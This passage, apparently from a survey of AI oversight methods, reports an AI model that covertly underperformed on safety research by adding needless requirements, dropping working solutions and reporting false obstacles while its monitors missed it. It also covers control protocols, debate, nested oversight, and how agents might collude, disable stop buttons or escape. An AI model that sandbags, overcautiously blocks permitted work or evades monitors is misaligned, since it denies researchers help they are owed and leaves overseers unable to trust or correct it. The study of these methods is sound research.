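An overseer who does not see what a step is for can ask the agent. The team's blog post, also titled *MONA*, allows her to base approval on the agent's explanation, or on thousands of hours of research into the step's likely consequences. Relying on explanations brings back the problem of persuasion, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can make cheating within a single step more likely. Research is safer but slow. A developer may have time for it before release, but an agent that keeps learning after release would need new approvals for as long as it ran.

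The overseer might also be tempted to trust odd steps because earlier ones turned out well. Outcomes would then influence the agent's training through her approval, and MONA would provide less protection.

If the overseer still can't see the point of a step, she should give it a low score, even though the agent will lose some good ideas along with the bad ones. But her score only trains the agent. She decides separately whether to let a particular step go ahead, and she may be able to do that without knowing its purpose if she knows it can do little damage.

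### Limiting what an agent can change

The simplest limits are caps and bans. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's Claude, while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An overseer can cap an agent's spending without knowing why it ordered the fish. But a ban covers only the actions that designers thought of, and open-ended work usually allows many ways to reach the same result.

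Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed around 2020, is more general. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue *other* goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula:

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, a₀)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. The designers also list other goals, and Q_i(s, a) is how much reward the agent could still earn on goal i after taking the action. The baseline action, a₀, is usually to do nothing. Σ sums over the goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

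Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's computer. The designers list two other goals, restoring last year's records and running new programs, and the agent could earn 10 on each if it did nothing. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Action | Reward | Restoring records | Running programs | Total change ÷ 20 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
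| Compress old files | 6 | 9 | 11 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Delete the archive | 10 | 0 | 14 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Take over other computers | 11 | 18 | 20 | 0.9 | 2 |

The agent compresses the files. The formula counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power it does not need. Someone has to estimate how each action would affect the listed goals, but the method does not require anyone to understand the agent's plan.

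If λ is below about 6.7, this agent deletes the archive or takes over the other computers, and if λ is above 60, it does nothing. The designers also have to list goals that the harm would affect, because deleting the archive would not be penalized if it made no difference to any goal on the list. The penalty applies to large improvements too, so a cautious agent might pass up a discovery that would do a lot of good. If the estimates come from the agent's own value functions, they may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, where the overseer needs them most.

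### Adjusting caution to the record

Overman and Bayati offer a way to set λ. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the estimates for other goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker language models:

score(s, a) = U(s, a) − λ × Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

U is the agent's own rating of the action, and q_i is overseer i's score. The overseers do not have to agree about what is good. An action is costly if their scores for it differ a lot from their scores for the baseline. After each action, someone reports the harm h, from 0 for none to 1, and the program updates λ:

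λ ← λ + η × (h − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore reverse the increase from one harmful action.

The method comes with a guarantee. After n actions,

average harm ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ_start) ÷ η + 1] ÷ n

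where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the agent always chooses the baseline. To see why, add up all the updates:

λ_now = λ_start + η × (total harm − αn)

Once λ passes λ_safe, the agent takes only the harmless baseline action and λ falls, so λ can never exceed λ_safe by more than one update, which limits the total harm. If λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 3 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11 ÷ n. With a target of 5%, the average harm after 1,100 actions is therefore at most 6%.

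Unlike a bound based on clean trials, this guarantee does not assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it needs several other assumptions:

- The baseline action never does harm.
- The overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If a harmful action gets exactly the same scores, no amount of caution will rule it out.
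- There are finitely many situations and actions.
- Someone observes the harm. If reports arrive up to D actions late, the extra term grows by D ÷ n. A health agent that advises 1,000 people a day will have given advice 3.65 million times before the first harm with a ten-year delay appears, and until then the guarantee is empty.

The method also loosens its restrictions as the agent builds up a clean record. Each harmless action lowers λ, so if harmful actions appeal to the agent, it will eventually take one. That may be acceptable for minor software bugs, but not for actions that could kill people. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

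The researchers tested the approach on 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a medium one and a minimal one, which served as the baseline. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the thorough patch. The overseers were ten separate runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the patch and four random files from the project.

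| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but the overseers' judgement seems to have added little. Choosing at random, with a 9% chance of accepting the thorough patch and a 91% chance of accepting the minimal one, would give nearly the same results. On average, it would let through 5% flawed patches and solve about 13.5% of the problems. Unlike random choice with fixed odds, the method adapted when the researchers raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, and the rate of flawed patches stayed within about two points of the target.

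The researchers had planted the flaws, so they could tell the program at once whether it had accepted one. A company would have to find each flaw itself, soon after accepting the patch. A company that could do that reliably could usually have found the flaw before accepting the patch.

Overman and Bayati also tried the method on text adventure games with moral choices. In one game, the average rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% without oversight to 12.7% with a target of 15%, and the agent earned about as many points as without oversight. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the agent earned about a quarter fewer points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and separate runs of the same model identified the violations, so both may have missed some of the same violations.

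### Speed and reversibility

Human approval is slow. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to review each one, reviewing them all would take about 17 people working without a break. If only 20 of those actions are hard to undo, one person could review just those and keep up. The agent could edit copies of files and run simulations freely, but it would need approval before making a payment or sending a message to a customer.

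Lindner similarly recommends that designers using MONA choose the longest step in which they are confident the agent cannot cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from.

It is not always obvious which actions people can undo. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and it loses nothing if the agent deletes only the backup. But an agent that deletes both destroys the data in two steps that each looked safe. A list of forbidden commands would miss this, so the program that decides what needs approval has to consider the current state of the system. The overseer is also more likely to overlook such a combination if she does not understand the agent's plan.

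Designers can make more actions reversible. A bank can hold a payment for a day, and a company can keep deleted files for a month where the agent cannot reach them. This gives people time to notice a mistake, but it does not help if the agent has already sent a secret to someone else. Delay can also do harm. If a heating program has to wait until morning for permission to fire the boiler, the pipes may freeze.

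European law does not yet settle how much human control agents need. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act suit agents poorly because agents are meant to work largely without people. They also argue that occasional checks do not enable regulators to step in when necessary. The Act was also written on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is unlikely for an agent that keeps learning. Its requirements for high-risk systems now take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

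A stop button helps only after someone notices a problem. OpenAI's monitoring may take half an hour to alert staff, and an agent that takes one action a second could take 1,800 more actions in that time. Spending caps and other automatic limits work faster than people can react.

Stopping can also be dangerous. An agent moving a database may have deleted the old copy before finishing the new one, and a driverless car cannot safely halt in the fast lane. In such cases the baseline action is not harmless, so the guarantee of Calibrated Collective Oversight does not apply. Before the agent starts, someone has to work out a safe way for it to stop and require it to keep that option open as it works.

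MONA weakens an agent's incentive to avoid being halted, because the later reward it would lose is not used to train its current actions. If disabling the stop button brings no immediate reward and the overseer does not approve of it, training gives the agent no reason to do it. This protection holds only while the overseer recognises such steps.

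## Using AI systems to help people judge

An overseer might recognise more of those steps with help from another AI system. People who cannot evaluate a plan can often evaluate an argument about it, or one small part of it. A juror who knows no accounting can still see that two invoices carry the same number once a lawyer puts them side by side. Researchers call methods based on this idea *scalable oversight*, because they hope the methods will let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task they are judging.

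### A debate about a sleep plan

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of a human judge. Suppose the health agent recommends a sedative every night, and a family doctor has to decide whether to allow it. One system, the proposer, defends the plan, and another, the opponent, attacks it. Each earns a reward if the doctor takes its side. An (invented) debate might go like this:

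1. The proposer cites the tracker, which records 90 more minutes of sleep a night.
2. The opponent replies that the tracker counts lying still as sleep, and that sedated people lie still.
3. The proposer answers that the tracker also uses the pulse, which slows during sleep.
4. The opponent answers that this sedative slows the pulse too, and that the user now walks 1,000 fewer steps a day, which is odd for someone well rested.

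The doctor can settle most of this by checking the drug's leaflet and the step count. She didn't have to think of checking these herself, because the opponent had a reason to look for the plan's weakest point. With a single adviser, which researchers call consultancy, she might have heard only the proposer's side.

The opponent cannot cite harm that nobody has observed. If the sedative damages people's health after ten years, the opponent can only point out that nobody has followed users for that long. The same objection applies to the evening walks and late dinners, so a doctor who always accepted that objection would reject the good plan as well.

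### What the theory proves

A debate can settle questions that are far too hard for the judge to answer alone, as an example from Go shows. Suppose the question is whether Black can force a win from some position, and the judge only knows how to count the score at the end. She could never examine every continuation, but the proposer can play Black, the opponent can play White, and she can count the result. A perfect proposer will win if Black has a forced win, whatever the opponent tries, and a perfect opponent will prevent a Black win otherwise, so one game of about 150 moves gives her the answer.

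The general form is

the answer is yes if: there is a p₁ such that for every r₁ there is a p₂ such that for every r₂ … v(x, p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂, …) = yes

where x is the question, the p's are the proposer's arguments, the r's are the opponent's replies, and v is the judge's verdict on the whole exchange. Irving and colleagues assumed that a person can solve only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a reasonable time. They showed that such a person could correctly judge debates on any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

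The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about the finished exchange, that the question can take this form, and that both debaters argue perfectly and actually try to defeat each other. Today's Go programs already violate the assumption of perfect play. Two copies of KataGo could both miss the encirclement attack, and the judge would then approve a losing plan.

The proof also does not explain how the debaters learn to argue well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who start out knowing neither the right answers nor exactly how the judge decides. After each debate they see only the judge's verdict, which may be wrong if they argued badly.

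In this setting the usual way of scoring debaters can fail. A perfect proposer would beat the opponent in every round, whatever the opponent did. An opponent that considers only its worst case therefore finds all its strategies equally good, including one that helps the proposer. In one example, the pair therefore has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer and keeping it forever. Lechner and colleagues suggest penalising the opponent only for losses it could have avoided, which reduces the expected number of mistakes in that example to at most 1.5. In another example, even opponents scored this way can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

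That supports cooperation only if the debaters are sincerely trying to find the right answer, and an overseer cannot assume they are. Two cooperating systems that were both trying to get the sedative approved could leave out the step count.

Wrong verdicts from a judge can do more harm than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. Lechner and colleagues prove that if cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the total to something proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the right answers, k wrong labels need not add many more than k mistakes. With d = 20 and k = 50, and leaving out constant factors, that is roughly 1,000 mistakes instead of 100. A doctor who judges thousands of debates will almost certainly get at least 50 of them wrong.

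### When the justification is a pattern

In the original theory, an AI system's advantage over its judge is that it calculates better. Lechner and colleagues think the advantage more likely comes from facts about the world that the system has learned and people have not. They argue that no physical computer, however intelligent, is likely to solve the hardest cases of problems that are hard for all computers. When a program appears to do so, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

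This doesn't rule out an advantage in computation, because a program can do a lot of ordinary calculation in the time a person takes to think, as AlphaGo did. But the point about facts fits experiential agents well, because they are supposed to succeed by having tried things that people have not, and what they learned may not take the form of an argument.

Suppose the health agent recommends evening walks and late dinners because similar plans worked in two million earlier cases. It knows no reason why they work. The opponent cannot refute the plan by reasoning about it, but it can attack the evidence:

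- Did the plan also work for people whose records the agent had not learned from?
- Did the agent count the people who gave up after a week?
- Were the people who tried the plan healthier to begin with?

A doctor can judge the answers without knowing why late dinners help. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose workings they don't fully understand, because good trial evidence supports them. Debate can therefore help people judge a learned strategy if the records still exist and someone can test the pattern on new cases.

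Debate helps much less if the only record of the pattern is in the agent's weights. The agent's value function may give the plan a high score, but the proposer cannot break that score down into claims for the doctor to check. If the proposer is rewarded for convincing her, it has an incentive to invent a medical reason. An opponent that has learned from the same experience may share the estimate and any error in it. The two systems could agree on a trial of the plan, but the doctor would then again have to judge it by its results.

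### Splitting the question and criticising the answer

Another method, iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides a hard question into easier ones. A person who has to decide whether the evening plan is safe for a million users might first ask whom it could harm, whether it interferes with common medicines, and whether the extra sleep lasts. AI assistants answer these questions, splitting them further where necessary, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and it helps people with harder questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the combined answers as a training signal for questions that nobody could have graded directly.

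Small errors can add up. If every question splits into three, four rounds of splitting produce 81 small questions. If assistants answer each one correctly 99% of the time and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion will be sound only about 44% of the time. Asking three assistants each question and taking the majority answer raises that to about 98% if they make their mistakes independently, though assistants from the same model probably will not.

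Some questions also cannot be answered one part at a time. If one assistant checks the deletion of a file and another checks the deletion of its backup, each could approve, and the agent could delete both unless somebody notices that the two deletions are not safe together. Splitting a question is hardest when a move's value depends on the whole board, as it did with AlphaGo's move 37.

In the simplest method, an AI system writes a critique of a plan and a person checks the flaws it points out. This is useful when flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. A critique that finds a real flaw can be enough to reject the plan, but one that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Suppose 20% of an agent's plans have a serious flaw and the critic finds 70% of those flaws. About 7% of the plans in which it finds nothing are still flawed. To calculate that figure, the overseer has to know what share of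 flaws the critic finds.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about long stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program verified the quotations. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters' advantage over the judges came from having read the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether debate works when the debaters reason better than their judge.

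Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks the same year, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy in all of them, but it reliably beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the experiments that favoured debate over consultancy assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A consultant that was usually honest would do better, but an overseer cannot count on having one. In earlier experiments with human consultants, judges often chose the wrong answer because the consultant hid the relevant evidence.

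Later studies have not settled how much debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge, with precautions to ensure that the judges did not already know the answers. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often than the rest, which could help an overseer decide when to seek a second opinion. Weaker language models gained little in most settings, and some became less accurate.

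That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to automate the judging. Automation matters because training an agent takes far more verdicts than people can give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about using automated judges in training. It compared debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone as ways to produce rewards for a stronger model.

The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step, instead of each trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. The stronger judges could probably learn from opposing arguments that the weakest could not follow. These figures come from a single pair of debating models.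 If they hold more widely, overseers would face an awkward choice, because the judges who most need the models to cooperate are also the least able to notice if the models have agreed on something false.

### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. They had language models play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat oversight. They rated the models' general ability by their Chatbot Arena scores and their skill in each role by the game results. Both ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 400 points ahead is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

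They then estimated the success of *nested* oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the system people want to control. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
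| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge when they debated. On one of the four sets of questions, though, more capable models were hardly better judges. In the programming game, capability helped the attackers much more than the overseers because more capable models produced working flaws more often. They were no better at hiding those flaws.

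Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on how hard the overseer's job is. At each step the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating in its role minus the overseer's rating in hers. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the total difference in general ability is again 400.

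| Steps in the chain | Success if equally able sides are evenly matched | Success if the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Shorter steps make each contest easier, but every step is another chance to fail. If the game does not favour the overseer, a chain of overseers is worse than a single one. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for tasks that favour overseers and where added ability helps overseers more than it helps their opponents.

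These estimates are rough. The models were playing roles, and pretending to escape from a company is much easier than doing it. The debate game also assumed that the debaters would sincerely oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Even so, debate had by far the highest estimated success rate of the four games, and that rate was still close to 50% and fell further for stronger systems.

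### AI systems as judges of research

Overseers would benefit from an AI assistant that can judge research, especially on AI safety, where experts often disagree and there may be no experiment that settles who is right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well current models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the proposals for each prompt, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

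At first the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, about as often as by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, but only when they also felt strongly. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

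The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable's result is only just distinguishable from guessing. However, Fable scored 48% at the lowest reasoning setting and improved when it had more time to reason.

Some of the mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt well, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on 18 of the pairs rose by 17 points. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong, a forum, doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

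The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would lead to good research. A model with better judgement than the researchers could therefore score badly, just as a strong Go program fails to predict some of the moves professionals would play. Nobody has evidence that this explains the low scores, and the effect of swapping the order suggests simpler faults. But an overseer with only this test could not tell whether a model's judgement was better or worse than people's.

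AI systems are more useful to researchers when the researchers can measure the outcome. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten faults that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten significantly. Overseers can already delegate much of this kind of work, but they have less need for an AI assistant's judgement in it, because the tests show whether a method worked.

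### An assistant that quietly does less

An assistant may also fail to give help that it is able to give. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research without telling anyone. Staff first noticed this in August, before the model's release. Astra was adding unnecessary requirements, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One researcher who was using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

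OpenAI tested whether models perform differently on safety research by giving them pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

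Monitors that read the model's reasoning were little help in detecting its underperformance. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report that in most of the sessions staff had noticed, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do less, and the company's monitors raised no alarm. Removing the runs in which Astra openly refused narrowed the performance gap from 6 points to 5. Also removing the runs in which it wrote that it would hold back narrowed the gap to 4.7. The gap shrank to 0.75 only when OpenAI removed every run with even a passing ethical doubt.

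A monitor could flag every such doubt, but most of the flags would probably concern work that Astra did properly. In OpenAI's internal records, 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety research contained such a doubt. Explicit decisions to hold back without telling the user appeared in only 0.25% of safety tasks.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as a strategy. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious, since much of this research involves things that sound harmful, such as teaching a model to evade monitors. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, and one automated grader gave relatively good marks for doing less without saying so, but OpenAI could not establish that this was the cause. According to their system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,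 the newer GPT-6.2 models are more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

A critic that quietly reduces its effort does the overseer the same harm whatever its motive. If it used to find 70% of flaws and now finds only 40%, the share of flawed plans among those it passes rises from 7% to 13%. Its reports look the same as before, because in both cases it mostly reports finding no flaws.

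### Checking assistants against one another

Comparisons exposed Astra's underperformance, which its chain of thought seldom revealed. A different model made progress on the same work, and Astra itself did better when the work was labelled differently. An overseer can make both comparisons without following any model's reasoning. She can also plant flaws in some plans and count how many each critic finds, although a critic that recognises a planted flaw may try harder on it than on a real one.

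The best argument for relying on AI assistants, even though none of them is fully trustworthy, is that they can check one another. If two critics each miss 30% of flaws independently, together they miss only 9%. An opponent rewarded for exposing the proposer has an incentive to do so even if it is not trying to help the user. To deceive the judge, a system would need every other system to fail to report the deception or make the same mistake.

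The case for using AI assistants depends on how independent they are. Most language models have learned from similar text, and developers often train one model on another's answers, so two assistants may miss the same flaws. An overseer can measure this by planting flaws in plans and checking whether the assistants miss the same ones. Using models from different companies, or giving them different evidence, should help. But if all of them learned to rate plans from the same flawed tracker readings, their agreement would add no evidence that a plan is good.

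Better judging also has a drawback, because a method that lets people reward work they could not otherwise assess will help developers train more capable agents. People will then depend on their assistants for more of what they need to know, including whether the assistants themselves are working. In the nested example, the best chain for the overseer with a 400-point advantage succeeds 58% of the time when the total gap in ability is 400 points. If her developer uses the same method to train an agent that is another 400 points stronger, her best chain succeeds only 33% of the time.

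## Extracting an agent's plans and concepts and teaching them to people

An overseer would depend less on AI assistants if she could read a plan directly from the agent's network, or learn enough of its strategy to judge the plan herself. An agent that writes nothing still computes its choices within its network, and researchers have found plans in the activations of networks that play chess or a puzzle game.

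### Finding a plan in a puzzle game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. The agent had no separate world model and no search program like AlphaGo's, but it played better when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

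The researchers guessed what such a plan might contain. For each square, the network might record whether the agent will later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. That gives five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. Once a game is over, anyone can fill in the correct labels from what the agent did. To find out whether the labels are already in the network beforehand, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that gives each label a score:

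score of label k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 activations that one layer of the network holds for the square, and w_k is a list of 32 weights for label k. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. With five labels the probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be working out the plan by itself. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board position instead of the activations, and these did far worse.

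When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the agent began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later actions more closely.

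A network can contain information that plays no part in its decisions, so a successful probe does not prove that the agent uses the plan. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route:

new g = g + w_never

They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. If the arrows were the agent's plan, the agent should then take that route. The table compares how often it did so with these weights and with random weights of similar size.

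| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route (probe / random) | Agent pushes a box the long way (probe / random) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The results with random weights varied widely between runs, and the changes to box routes in the first layer worked only a little over half the time. But the overall pattern is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probe reads.

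### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, normally combines a network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search to see whether the network looks ahead on its own. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. Each puzzle has a best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

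The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares mattered. They made a small change to a puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela's network on both boards, then copied one square's activations from the altered board into the run on the original. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the right move, that square's activations had held information the network needed.

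The square where the *third* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one layer lowered the log-odds of the right first move, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% to about 37%.

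A probe also identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour looking ahead and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this behaviour varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), another follow-up, reports that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. An overseer who finds a good plan in an agent's activations therefore cannot assume that the agent will follow it.

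### What a probe can miss

Both teams knew what they were looking for. They could name the chess moves and box pushes, and they could get the right answers from the best line or from the rest of the game. The designer of the health agent could similarly train a probe to predict whether the agent is about to recommend a sedative, but could not train one for a side effect that nobody has thought of. If a probe finds nothing, the plan may be absent, or the network may store it in a form that the probe's simple formula cannot read.

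Familiar concepts may still explain much of what an experiential agent does. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. To find concepts that people do not already have, researchers need a method that does not start from a list of human concepts.

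### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's own choices. In any position, its search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, much like a probe's, that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

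find the v with the smallest Σ|v_i| such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations at step t of the preferred line and the inferior one. Keeping the sum of the weights' sizes small sets most of them to zero, so each concept depends on few activations. (The comparison needs a margin in practice, because a v made up entirely of zeros would otherwise pass.)

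Suppose a layer has three activations. They are (3, 1, 5) and then (4, 2, 5) along the preferred line, and (1, 1, 5) and then (1, 3, 5) along the inferior line. At both steps, the first activation is higher in the preferred line, the second is never higher, and the third is the same in both lines. If the preferred line has to score at least 1 point more at each step, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The researchers would then look for other positions where the same v separates good lines from bad ones, and use those positions as examples of the concept.

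AlphaZero may also choose a line because that line avoids something, such as losing a piece, and in that case the inequality reverses. To reduce noise, Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several inferior ones that branched off at different points. They focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas learned late in training.

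Many of the resulting concepts were either well known or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, a concept had to be teachable to another AI system. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students improved more this way than by studying ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

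Second, a concept had to be new. The researchers tried to reconstruct each v from patterns in the network's activations on grandmasters' games, and separately from patterns in its activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would survive both filters. The test measures novelty only indirectly, because grandmasters might know an idea that seldom appears in their games.

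### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but without any name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

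| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it off, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently pointless detour matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. A grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

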